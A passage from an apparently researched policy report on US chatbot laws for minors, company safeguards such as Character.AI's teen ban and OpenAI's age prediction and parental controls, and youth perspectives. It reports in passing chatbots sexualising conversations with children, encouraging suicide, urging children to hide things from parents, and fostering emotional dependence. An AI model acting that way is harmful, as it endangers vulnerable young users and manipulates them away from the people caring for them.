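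Iowa's law clearly covers Character.AI and Replika. ChatGPT has its own app, so the exemption doesn't help OpenAI, but the company could argue that ChatGPT's primary purpose is to answer questions and do tasks. If courts accepted both arguments, the law would apply mainly to dedicated companion apps, which a minority of teenagers use.

States can pass chatbot laws without exempting chatbots embedded in other platforms. Georgia's SB 540, which became law, covers them, as Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) notes.

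Rep. Miller-Meeks' *Conversational AI Services Act*, a House bill from an Iowa Republican, has almost the same definition and exemption. Both texts define an account holder as "an individual to which an account or profile" belongs, where "to whom" would be correct. Two drafters are unlikely to have made that error independently, so one text probably comes from the other or both come from a third, though the error doesn't show who wrote the original.

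### Colorado passes a bill that a bereaved mother opposed

Cynthia Montoya, whose daughter Juliana died in 2023, went to Colorado's legislators to help design a chatbot law, but later asked the governor to veto a chatbot bill.

Representative Sean Camacho, a Denver Democrat, introduced House Bill 1263 in February 2026. He said the sponsors had worked with technology companies on rules the companies could reasonably implement, according to The Colorado Sun's *AI chatbots operating in Colorado would have to take steps* (2026). At that point, no company or organisation had registered to lobby against the bill.

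As introduced, Colorado's *House Bill 26-1263* listed six exemptions, including features within other software and voice-activated assistants. On 26 March a House committee replaced "minor users" with "minor account holders", which would have left out a child who used a parent's account or no account at all. Montoya testified against the bill that day. "No bill is better than this bill," she said, according to Colorado Newsline's *Parents say Colorado chatbot bill wouldn’t do enough to protect kids*. She thought it would lead parents to believe their children were safe when they weren't. The committee passed it by ten votes to three.

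Her other main objection was to the phrase "reasonable measures", because she thought companies would decide for themselves what was reasonable. Camacho answered that this is a well-known legal standard, like the one that requires landlords to keep homes habitable. He has a point, since a court or the attorney general can disagree with a company about what is reasonable. But under this law, the attorney general has to bring a case first.

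Dawn Reinfeld of Blue Rising, a nonprofit that opposed Colorado's AI chatbot bill, says in Denver7's *Colorado parents and advocates say the AI chatbot bill doesn't do enough* that large technology companies were allowed to help write their own rules while legislators ignored bereaved parents. Healthier Colorado, an advocacy group that supported the bill, says the industry did not write it. Both could be right if the sponsors wrote the text themselves but cleared it with companies first.

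In May, Senator Kyle Mullica, whose district includes Montoya's home, cited Juliana's death when he proposed requiring chatbots to end any conversation that turned sexual. His amendment passed. Another amendment, meant to address Montoya's concern that companies need only take "technically feasible" measures, failed. The Miami Herald's *Colorado Senate approves bill regulating AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Montoya still wanted a veto and said technology companies had "undoubtedly" shaped the bill behind the scenes. The Senate passed the bill 24 to 11, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 29 May.

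She lost on the bill as a whole, but the text moved towards some of her demands. According to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the enacted law covers minors with or without accounts and requires companies to estimate users' ages. The penalty rose from $1,000 to $5,000 per violation while the bill was in the legislature. In the Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, the exemption for embedded features no longer applied to chatbots on social media platforms or to features designed to simulate emotional companionship, so Meta AI inside Instagram would be covered. The numbering suggests that the list of exemptions had doubled from six to twelve.

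Her influence on this is hard to judge. The Senate committee hearing record (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) shows that the sponsors arrived with that amendment and handed it out before she spoke. If her objections influenced it, they did so earlier, in the House or in private. Other groups were also making similar objections.

The amendment that Mullica proposed in Juliana's name may also be narrower than it sounds. The official summary describes a protocol for chatbots to stop engaging "in response to a user prompt" about sexual conduct with a minor. According to the chat logs, bots introduced sexual content to Juliana uninvited. If the statute follows the summary, this clause wouldn't apply when the chatbot starts such a conversation, though the general duty to prevent explicit content would still apply.

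Representative Javier Mabrey, another sponsor, said that Polis, a wealthy technology investor who has often opposed tighter business regulation, might have vetoed a stronger bill. So the governor may have limited the bill as much as any lobbyist did. Polis leaves office in January, and Montoya wants to work on a new bill in the next session. CBS News' *Colorado AI chatbot bill signed into law restricting interactions with children* reports that she fears closing the loopholes will take several years. The sponsors wanted at least some protection in place while they worked on improvements.

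The attorney general may settle part of the dispute over vague wording. In August his office proposed rules on what counts as reasonable or technically feasible, including whether effective safeguards were available and how well the company tested and monitored its chatbot. The comment period closed on 26 October. Tobey and colleagues expect that other states and courts may look to the final rules, because no other state has published comparable guidance.

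### Congress since the hearing

Some members of Congress were worried about chatbots before Megan Garcia, Matthew Raine and Jane Doe testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. That August, Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, wrote to Meta after Reuters reported on an internal policy document about what its chatbots could say. Meta blamed "erroneous and inconsistent" notes in the document, according to Semafor's *Uncommon bonds*. Schatz later co-wrote one of the main chatbot bills, so journalism also helped put the issue before Congress.

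Congress has not enacted any of the bills below. Unless both chambers pass them before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

| Bill | What it would require | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (Hawley) | Bar minors from companion chatbots | Passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously; no vote of the full Senate reported |
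| KIDS Act (Guthrie) | Tell every user every three hours that the chatbot isn't human | Passed the House; the Senate has its own bills |
| CHATBOT Act (Cruz and Schatz) | Family accounts that let parents control how children use chatbots | Passed a Senate committee |
| Youth AI Privacy Act (Markey) | Tell minors that the chatbot isn't human, among other protections | Passed a Senate committee |
| SAFE KIDS Act (Curtis and Schiff) | A federal framework on child safety, privacy and parents' control | Introduced 23 June; no committee vote reported |
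| Kim–Husted bill | Parental safeguards; no encouragement of self-harm and no romance with children | Introduced 30 July; no committee vote reported |
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin) | A federal right to sue AI companies over harm | Introduced; no committee vote reported |

The GUARD Act is the strictest of these bills and the one that families have pressed for most publicly. The CHATBOT Act, which Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced days before the committee took up the GUARD Act, leaves the decision to parents. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) describes the bill as an early test of whether Congress can write rules that survive First Amendment challenges, which have defeated many state laws on children's online safety. Civil-liberties groups don't necessarily prefer it to the GUARD Act, and Mullin (2026) attacks it for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *The CHATBOT Act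 Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*.

The House and Senate haven't agreed on how strict the rules should be. On 29 June 2026 the House overwhelmingly passed a package of online child-safety measures, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). On 5 August a Senate committee advanced four bills on addictive design and chatbots. Several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The committee unanimously approved one of the four, the broader Kids Online Safety Act. The Act's supporters still have to work out their differences with the House, according to Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*.

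The senators' criticism looks fair on chatbots. Gluck and Fryc track 19 kinds of provision, and they mark two in the House's KIDS Act and seven in the CHATBOT Act. The KIDS Act has advanced furthest but does the least about chatbots, though the count doesn't measure how well any of the provisions would work.

The newer Senate bills address the families' complaints more directly. The SAFE KIDS Act responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support and companionship, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The bill by Andy Kim, a Democrat, and Jon Husted, a Republican, would prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Garcia had described both kinds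 of chatbot behavior to senators.

States are continuing with their own bills while Congress debates. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, although his plan for overriding state AI laws exempts child safety.

### Who gets a bill passed and who sets its scope

Colorado's bill passed against the wishes of the only parent from the state in the debate who blamed a chatbot for a child's death. Her daughter's story still helped to pass it, because supporters cited the harm to families as a reason not to wait another year. The popular explanation that families get these laws passed and companies decide how far they reach oversimplifies the families' role.

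In New York, Governor Hochul said there had been "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'*). She was also days away from an election. In Congress, the families' campaign has helped the GUARD Act win unanimous support in committee, but the full Senate has not voted on it. Testimony may therefore do more to get a bill noticed than to get it through the later stages, when leaders choose which bills to bring to a vote and the two chambers have to agree on a text.

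The second part of the explanation, that companies influence the scope of bills, has more support. Companies helped shape Colorado's bill before the public saw it, and Google proposed wording in Hawaii. But companies don't always get the scope they want. Colorado narrowed its exemption after parents and advocates objected, and New York passed a strict law.

Researchers could collect better evidence. State hearing records usually list the witnesses, so a researcher could compare what happened to similar bills with and without testimony from affected families. Families may choose to testify where a bill already has a good chance, so the comparison would have to account for that. To study what shaped the bills' scope, the researcher could check whether exemptions like Iowa's appear more often in states where Google or its trade groups lobbied on the bill. The most direct evidence would be the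 emails and draft texts that companies sent to sponsors. Reporters can request these under public-records laws, though some state legislatures have exempted themselves.

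## What the companies changed, and when

Most state chatbot laws don't take effect until 2027, so companies designed most of the safeguards American teenagers see today. The table lists the companies' main changes since October 2024 alongside the events that came shortly before, which may or may not have caused them.

| Date | Company | Change | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2024 | Character.AI | Helpline pop-up; stricter filters for minors | Garcia's lawsuit, the same week |
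| 12 December 2024 | Character.AI | Separate model for under-18s; parental controls promised | A second lawsuit, by two Texas families, in the news on 10 December |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls, with alerts about self-harm | The Raines' lawsuit in August; the Senate hearing and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry that month |
| October 2025 | Meta | Parents to be able to block AI characters, from early 2026 | Reuters' August report on Meta's leaked chatbot guidelines |
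| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI | End of open-ended chat for under-18s, by 25 November | More lawsuits; regulators' inquiries; a press investigation; SB 243, signed on 13 October |
| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI | Age prediction | The attorneys general's letter in December; SB 243 in force from 1 January |
| 13 July 2026 | OpenAI | Alert to parents when a linked teenager's account is banned for violent activity | The Tumbler Ridge school shooting in February |
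| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teens | Final weeks of negotiation over Adam's Law |
| Undated | Google | Child-safety features for Gemini | No event it can be matched to |

Google's record is the least clear. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists it with OpenAI among the companies that have adopted child-safety features, but gives no dates and calls the features largely voluntary.

### Character.AI took a year to get from filters to a ban

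Character.AI responded to Garcia's lawsuit on the day she filed it, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It published condolences to the family and a list of new features, which TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes. If the system detected words related to suicide or self-harm, a pop-up would direct the user to a national helpline. The company also promised to get better at removing inappropriate content, especially for minors. Such features usually take more than a day to build, so the lawsuit probably affected the timing of the announcement more than its contents.

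Character.AI made a second round of changes in December 2024. OODA Loop's *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens* reports that the company had spent the past month developing separate models for adults and teenagers. If so, the work began after Garcia sued but before the Texas families did. The new version also restricted replies that referred to self-harm, according to Dataconomy (2024), and the company planned better reminders of time spent on the platform. Parental controls were still in development. The parents who were suing said they hadn't known their children used the app.

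These changes did not alter the basic product. A 14-year-old could still spend an evening talking to a chatbot that played a romantic partner, though its replies were now more cautious.

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November, according to Nolan (2025) in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit that would shrink as the date approached. In a statement quoted by The American Bazaar, the company called the change "the right thing to do" given the questions about how teenagers should use the technology.

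Teenagers could still use the rest of the app. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes Stories, the main replacement for chat, in which a user picks two or three characters, a genre and a premise, and makes choices that steer the plot. Minors could still read their old chats, according to eMarketer's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

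The ban works only if the company knows who is under 18. At first it judged age by the type of character a user chose to talk to, eMarketer reports. While the company was still preparing the ban, new users only had to type in a date of birth, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education site. After the ban, ParentsTogether's *Character AI just became the first major AI chatbot platform* found that the company checked the ages of existing children's accounts but not of new adult ones. Children who had given their real age lost access, but a child could still get in by opening a new account with a false birthday. The group also objected to some of the Stories, in which cartoon characters act out disturbing scenes.

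Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, who represents several of the families, called the ban a "good first step". She told Nolan that the company hadn't explained how it would verify ages while protecting privacy, and that suddenly cutting off teenagers who had become dependent on a character might affect them psychologically. This complicates the case for bans, because the children most attached to a chatbot are the ones a ban is meant to protect. Character.AI phased the ban in over four weeks, with a falling time limit. Jain also pointed out that the change didn't protect adults, since the features that encourage dependence stayed in the product.

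### How OpenAI estimates a user's age

OpenAI chose to keep teenagers and treat them differently from adults, so it needed a way to identify them. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user talks about. A prediction can override the date of birth someone entered at sign-up, and it can change as the system gets more information.

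If the model predicts that a user is under 18, ChatGPT switches to the teenage version, which limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic role-play, dangerous viral challenges and content promoting extreme dieting. OpenAI says it also uses the teenage version when it isn't confident about someone's age. An adult wrongly classified as under 18 can send a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company, which tells OpenAI the result and deletes the image within seven days.

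An adult placed in the teenage version will notice and can complain, but a 14-year-old placed in the adult version has no reason to complain and may be pleased. OpenAI therefore gets far less feedback about the error that worries parents. A new account is also likely to be harder to classify, because the system has little behaviour to go on.

OpenAI had motives for age prediction beyond protecting teenagers. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, expected an "adult mode" to arrive in ChatGPT in early 2026, and Altman had talked of allowing mature content for adults who verified their age. A company that wants to offer such content needs a way to keep children from seeing it. In its announcement, OpenAI presented age prediction as a way to "treat adults like adults" as well as to protect the young.

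### What a linked parent account shows

According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent links their account to a teenager's by sending an invitation, which the teenager has to accept. The parent can then change certain settings but can't read or monitor any conversation. Either of them can unlink the accounts at any time, and the parent is notified if the teenager does.

The default settings matter because many parents will never change them. Memory and the extra filter on sensitive content are both on. OpenAI doesn't use a linked teenager's chats to improve its models unless someone allows it. Quiet hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, are off until a parent sets them.

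Before OpenAI alerts a parent about self-harm, software looks for messages that suggest a serious risk, and a small team of trained reviewers decides whether there are signs of acute distress. If there are, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification, with links to helplines and only as much about the chat as it thinks necessary. When it launched the system in *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the alerts would sometimes be false alarms and said this was better than staying silent. It was also working out when to contact the police or emergency services if it couldn't reach a parent.

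The alert added in July 2026 has a higher threshold. OpenAI tells a parent about violence when it bans the teenager's account, and says it doesn't intend the alert to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger.

Meta planned to show parents more. Its controls, as Nolan describes them, would let parents block AI characters altogether or one at a time, and see summaries of the topics their teenagers discuss with AI. The Raines might have learned from a summary that their son no longer used ChatGPT just for homework, months before a crisis alert would have reached them. If a child had been asking about sexuality, parents would see that too, and that loss of privacy would harm some children. OpenAI's design protects privacy better but gives parents almost no information until the company's staff judge that the child is in serious trouble.

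The settings and alerts do not work for a teenager who refuses the invitation. Adam Raine was hiding his distress from his family, so he may well have refused one, although an invitation might have prompted a conversation.

### Which pressure came first

Of the changes companies made, OpenAI's parental controls are the one the families can most plausibly take credit for. OpenAI announced them about a week after the Raines sued, before the Senate hearing and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry. ChatGPT had been on the market for almost three years without them. The controls also address Matthew Raine's complaint that the company's systems flagged danger and nobody told the parents. In its launch announcement, OpenAI doesn't mention the Raines. It credits experts, Common Sense Media and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and quotes Robbie Torney, who had testified at the same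 Senate hearing as Raine, calling the controls "a good starting point". Those people may have improved the design, but the lawsuit is the most likely reason for the timing.

Regulators have a stronger claim to having prompted Character.AI's ban. The company said it was responding at least partly to regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter in its chats. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to explain how their chatbots affect children. Such an order requires a company to describe its safety testing to an agency that can later sue it, but doesn't accuse it of breaking the law or require it to change its product.

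State attorneys general were also investigating Character.AI, some apparently because of Garcia's suit, so the families influenced the ban indirectly.

Press reports had quicker but narrower effects. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a Character.AI bot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The bot had logged more than 3,000 conversations, and it kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child. Character.AI later removed it and several other bots that the Bureau had flagged. The company told Gizmodo that the characters are for entertainment and that a disclaimer in every chat reminds users to treat what the characters say as fiction.

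Meta's case began when Reuters obtained leaked internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them, and by late October it had announced its parental controls. Leaked guidelines are harder to dismiss than a transcript of one terrible conversation, because a company can't easily call a written rule a malfunction.

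The letter from 42 state attorneys general came too late to explain most of these changes. They sent it in December 2025, after OpenAI's parental controls and Character.AI's ban. Age prediction followed in January, but OpenAI was already describing its plans for it in September. The letter did add a legal theory. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which quotes the letter, the attorneys general called sycophantic and delusional outputs "dark patterns", along with designs that make a chatbot seem human or manipulate users into staying. Consumer protection officials already pursue companies over dark patterns, so the term implied that they might not need a new law.

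The letter may have had more influence on ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says ChatGPT shouldn't use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The attorneys general had objected to human-like design, but so had the families, the American Psychological Association and the people who wrote Adam's Law. OpenAI had previewed its principles for under-18s with the association, and the association's Mitch Prinstein had testified beside the parents. By August 2026, the influence of each group could no longer be separated from that of the others.

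Upcoming laws are still the best explanation for that product. OpenAI launched it on 18 August, while negotiating over Adam's Law and less than two weeks before the final vote. Several of its features resemble the bill's requirements, including the limits on romance and on claims to have feelings. California's SB 243 already required two others, break reminders and notices that ChatGPT is an AI, for users an operator knew to be minors.

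OpenAI has not adopted the parts of the law that would reduce use the most. Under Adam's Law, memory will be off and children's time will be capped by default. OpenAI's help page for parents lists memory as on by default, and the only time limit it describes is quiet hours, which parents have to set. These two rules would have been natural choices if the company had been adopting the law early out of conviction, since the families' complaints centre on memory and endless availability.

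### Companies that were sued and companies that weren't

Lawsuits seem to make companies act faster, but other pressures can also prompt changes. Character.AI responded to its first suit within days, and OpenAI launched parental controls about five weeks after the Raines sued. Meta's own controls came about two months after the Reuters report, with no bereaved parent at the centre of the story. Anthropic bars users under 18.

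The two companies that families sued most prominently also made opposite choices, with Character.AI shutting teenagers out of its main product and OpenAI building them their own version of ChatGPT. The difference probably has more to do with the businesses than with the lawsuits. Character.AI sells companionship, so it couldn't remove the risk for teenagers and keep the product. OpenAI argues that most teenagers use ChatGPT for particular projects, and it has a great deal to gain from students who will keep using it as adults. Five companies with different products are too few to separate the effect of being sued from other influences.

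Companies also had a commercial incentive to bring users back, which they could pursue even while adding parental controls. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites leaked documents in which Meta was teaching its chatbots to start conversations unprompted, to try to win back users who had drifted away. The documents surfaced in 2025, the same year as the guidelines on romantic talk.

Character.AI's bankruptcy may discourage other companies from copying its ban. It filed in October 2026, less than a year after the ban. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The ban may have driven away users, but so may the lawsuits and the publicity, and a rival's board may not distinguish between these causes.

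### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, had just finished testing ChatGPT as a teenager would encounter it when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. After the launch, the institute set up the same kinds of accounts, confirmed that they were in the new mode, and ran the same prompts, more than 4,000 in all. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October 2026, rates ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and calls on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it for now.

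Some protections held up, and ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play. It did worse at three things that matter more to the families:

- Crisis referrals. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to help in more than one in four of the conversations where the testers thought a referral was warranted. It fell below the institute's 95% standard on three of the five most serious harms.
- Alerts to parents. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. No alert came. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.
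- Age prediction. Test accounts registered to adults never moved to the teenage version over many days, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

The institute also found that ChatGPT still responded like a friend when teenagers treated it as a person, and that some protections had got worse since the launch.

OpenAI disputes the findings. It says in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete". This is a serious objection to the result on alerts. If alerts worked even half the time and each account was independent, the chance of getting no alerts from twelve accounts would be about one in 4,000. But if the controls weren't active yet, all the accounts would fail together. That would also explain why alerts came only for the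 older accounts. The institute attributed this to those accounts' history of sensitive chats. Still, whether alerts are faulty or not yet active makes little difference to a parent unless OpenAI says clearly when the protection begins.

The objection doesn't apply to the other two results. ChatGPT can give a teenager a helpline number without parental controls, and the accounts registered to adults tested age prediction. The missed referrals are the most worrying finding, because a referral is the simplest thing a chatbot can do in a crisis and SB 243 already requires a protocol for it.

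Adults wrote the study's prompts. Real teenagers may express distress less directly, which could make it harder to detect, or over a longer period, which could make it easier. The before-and-after comparison also can't separate the new mode's effects from those of any other change OpenAI made to ChatGPT that summer. Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates, and has both lobbied against OpenAI and worked with it on a ballot measure. It had praised the parental controls a year earlier, so it is hard to dismiss the rating as coming from a group that always opposes OpenAI.

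ChatGPT for Teens seems to handle sexual content fairly well but is unreliable when a child is in crisis. Character.AI's ban needs a similar test, in which researchers open new accounts with false birth dates and record how long they can keep chatting.

### How the changes could weaken

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that companies can quietly walk back voluntary safeguards. Its evidence concerns general safety commitments, such as those made to the White House in 2023, not the withdrawal of a particular protection for children, though a safeguard can also weaken without being withdrawn.

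Exceptions can weaken parental controls. Parents can set Study Hours, when ChatGPT is supposed to guide a teenager through homework instead of giving answers. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that a teenager could leave this mode by deleting a tag from the start of the message, and that a new button let them skip straight to the answer. This matters little compared with suicide, but it shows that a feature can stop restricting anyone while the company's announcement still lists it.

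Age prediction could also remove protection that a family already has. OpenAI ends parental controls and stops alerts when it identifies a linked user as 18 or older. It tells the parent, but if it is wrong, the teenager has to correct the mistake by verifying their age and accepting a new invitation. If ChatGPT becomes more permissive for adults, teenagers it mistakes for adults will be exposed to more than before.

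The third way is a sale, which state attorneys general fear in Character.AI's bankruptcy. CBS News describes Disney's licence as non-exclusive and perpetual, so other buyers could also acquire the technology, without Character.AI's limits on minors. Adam's Law will apply to anyone who offers such a chatbot to children in California, but most of its duties start in July 2027, and a buyer offering one in another state would be subject to any rules that state has.

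## What teenagers have asked for

Youth organisations complained to regulators about companion chatbots months before Megan Garcia, Matthew Raine and Jane Doe testified to the Senate. The organisations object to many of the same design features as the parents, and at least one wants a similar ban. Teenagers who use the chatbots for company or support are often more doubtful about restrictions, and legislators have hardly heard from them.

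### Complaints and bills

On 28 January 2025 Encode and the Young People's Alliance, another youth organisation, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Luka, the company that makes Replika (Chow, *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*, 2025). The Tech Justice Law Project, which had helped bring Garcia's lawsuit three months earlier, joined them. The groups alleged that Luka's advertisements promised relief from loneliness without clinical evidence and carried testimonials from users who didn't exist (Tech Justice Law Project, *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint*, 2025). They also alleged that Luka aimed some advertisements at teenagers and made the app seem as human as possible, which led users to depend on it emotionally. Adam Billen, a vice president at Encode, called Replika "a manipulative platform" that exploits its users.

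The youth groups' complaint was about what a company told its customers and how it designed its product, so it didn't depend on anyone having died. State attorneys general later made similar deception claims against OpenAI, though there is no public evidence that they took the idea from the youth groups. Luka was also one of the companies that 42 attorneys general wrote to in December 2025.

The Young People's Alliance then joined 21 other organisations in a June 2025 complaint about "therapist" chatbots, which the Consumer Federation of America (2025) published. It also backed a North Carolina bill by Jim Burgin, a Republican state senator, that would give chatbot companies a "duty of loyalty". Pluribus News reports that companies would have to serve the best interests of every user, put safety first in an emergency and take steps to stop users becoming emotionally dependent. This would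 go further than a duty of care. There was no report of the bill becoming law by early December 2026.

In California, Billen urged senators to pass AB 1064, which Newsom later vetoed. Encode then supported SB 1119, which became Adam's Law, and asked legislators to strengthen it.

Design It For Us, a coalition of young activists, grew out of the 2022 campaign for California's Age-Appropriate Design Code. That law puts duties on online services that children are likely to use, regardless of what their parents do. In *We're demanding a better online world for everyone*, the coalition claims 330 members and a wider network of more than 12,000 young people. Judges have blocked parts of the code on free speech and vagueness grounds, although a federal appeals court rejected a broader challenge in 2026, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Youth groups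 that want limits on chatbot design can expect to face the same legal arguments.

### A youth group that wants a ban

Some youth advocates, like some parents, want to bar minors from companion chatbots rather than just improve the design. In November 2025 the Young People's Alliance joined family, consumer and child-safety groups in recommending that only adults have access to chatbots that build relationships or behave like humans. The recommendations resemble the GUARD Act, the Senate bill that bereaved parents have campaigned for, according to Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions* (2025). Sam Hiner, the alliance's executive director, called AI companions a "crutch" that weakens children's ability to connect with other people.

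This ban also restricts how companies design chatbots for teenagers. The coalition defines a chatbot as human-like if its behavior might convince someone that it is sentient or has feelings and wants of its own. A company could still offer a 15-year-old a chatbot that explains chemistry, as long as it didn't act as if it missed him when he logged off. But somebody would have to check his age, and teenagers who use these products have complained about age checks.

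Youth organisations mainly want to hold companies responsible, through loyalty duties, enforcement by regulators and a right to sue. Parents want those things too, but they also want companies to tell them when their own child is in danger.

The term "youth advocates" can also mislead because it can mean advocates for young people or advocates who are young. Pluribus News' *Youth advocates push for California chatbot regulation* uses it for a coalition that wrote to senators about AB 1064 and cited the deaths of two teenage boys. The two kinds of advocates often sign the same letters, and a legislator who has met one may believe they have heard from the other.

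### What users say the chatbots give them

Common Sense Media (2025) commissioned a national survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. According to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, 18% had used AI companions to practise conversation, 12% for emotional or mental-health support and 12% for role-play. About a third of teenagers found these conversations at least as satisfying as talking to friends. About a third of users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, according to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*. The organisation recommends that nobody under 18 use these products, though many of the teenagers it surveyed would probably disagree.

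*What Parents Can See*, published in September 2026, compared what parents and teenagers write about AI companions on Reddit. Teenagers described benefits more often than parents (40% versus 30%), and the benefit they named most was emotional support. Some said that talking to a chatbot was less embarrassing because it couldn't form an opinion of them. One valued a companion that was "always by my side 24/7, no matter what". The bereaved families blame this constant availability, among other features, and both accounts can be accurate.

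Parents in the study mentioned the rarer benefits, such as conversation without social pressure, almost always on behalf of younger or neurodivergent children. One parent noticed that their five-year-old spoke more fluently with a chatbot than with classmates or friends. One parent found messages encouraging suicide in a daughter's chat history. Teenagers reported harm too, including an AI "therapist" that told a user they were worthless.

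Some teenagers describe use that they can't control. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) matched their posts to the six signs that psychologists use for behavioural addiction:

- the activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience);
- they use it to change their mood;
- they need more of it over time (tolerance);
- they feel bad without it (withdrawal);
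- it causes conflict in the rest of their life;
- they go back to it after stopping (relapse).

The researchers also found intense attachment and simulated intimacy, which they think set this apart from overuse of games or social media.

People who post about a chatbot on Reddit probably feel more strongly about it than most users, and researchers can't easily check their ages. So these studies show the range of teenagers' experiences but not how common each one is. They are still the best evidence of how dependence feels to teenagers, because most of the families' evidence comes from parents who read the chats afterwards.

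### What they think of restrictions

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (September 2026) covers young users' reactions to age limits. Some supported stronger protection for minors but thought that abruptly cutting everyone off did harm, especially to those who relied on a companion to cope. They objected to rules that treated sexual content as all that mattered about the product and removed emotional and creative support along with it. They wanted companies to restrict the dangerous uses and leave the rest.

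Age checks also bothered them. One user stopped using a platform that asked for a face scan because they feared being hacked or identified. Others said that telling a chatbot their age hadn't reliably stopped it from turning sexual. From a teenager's point of view, age checks require them to give up personal information without reliably protecting them.

*AI Is Changing Teens' Lives* (Fischer, Harrison and Figueroa, 2026) reports similar views from interviews and discussions with dozens of teenagers. Nico Fischer was a high-school senior when the article appeared, and his co-authors work on young people's mental health. Most of the teenagers said that bans alone wouldn't work, because many teenagers would get round the age checks and some would end up on worse products. Many said that users could easily ignore the reminders that New York requires chatbots to give. They would rather the chatbot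 nudged them towards other people or offline activities. They didn't want AI to replace therapists but thought it could help when they couldn't reach one or felt ashamed to try.

Teenagers' comment that they tune out reminders that a chatbot is AI deserves more attention. If they are right, a provision found in all twelve state laws does little for them. A company could test this cheaply by comparing how long teenagers keep chatting after a reminder and after a suggestion to call a friend.

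The Uehiro Oxford Institute, a centre for practical ethics, developed its recommendations with young people. It wants the government to restrict human-like and engagement-maximising design for under-16s, whether or not the product offers romance. It warns that bans and age gates take choices away from young people without giving companies a reason to improve.

Parents who haven't lost a child may be closer to this position than the hearings suggest. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) describes how eight parents and 13 developmental psychologists assessed real exchanges between young people and AI companions. Both groups judged each exchange by its context, including the child's age and maturity, the AI character's age and what the child was trying to do. They suggested film-style age ratings and cards describing how a character is likely to behave. Eight parents are too few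 to represent parents in general, but their answers would be hard to turn into a single ban.

### Should a parent be told?

The parents who argue for notice believe they could have stepped in if they had known. Cynthia Montoya didn't know that her daughter Juliana was talking to chatbots, as Colorado Newsline reports. Matthew Raine learned what Adam had told ChatGPT only after Adam's death. Garcia made a related argument for SB 243, telling California legislators that with a law requiring suicide protocols her son "might still be alive today", according to Transparency Coalition's *Heartbreaking testimony in California Assembly for AI companion chatbot bill SB 243*.

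Some chatbots have told children "you don't have to tell your parents, you can just talk to me", according to Alexis Hiniker, a University of Washington researcher who has reviewed the transcripts and is quoted in Government Technology's *Washington May Push AI Companies to Add Mental Health Safeguards*. A company whose product does this is in a poor position to argue for children's privacy.

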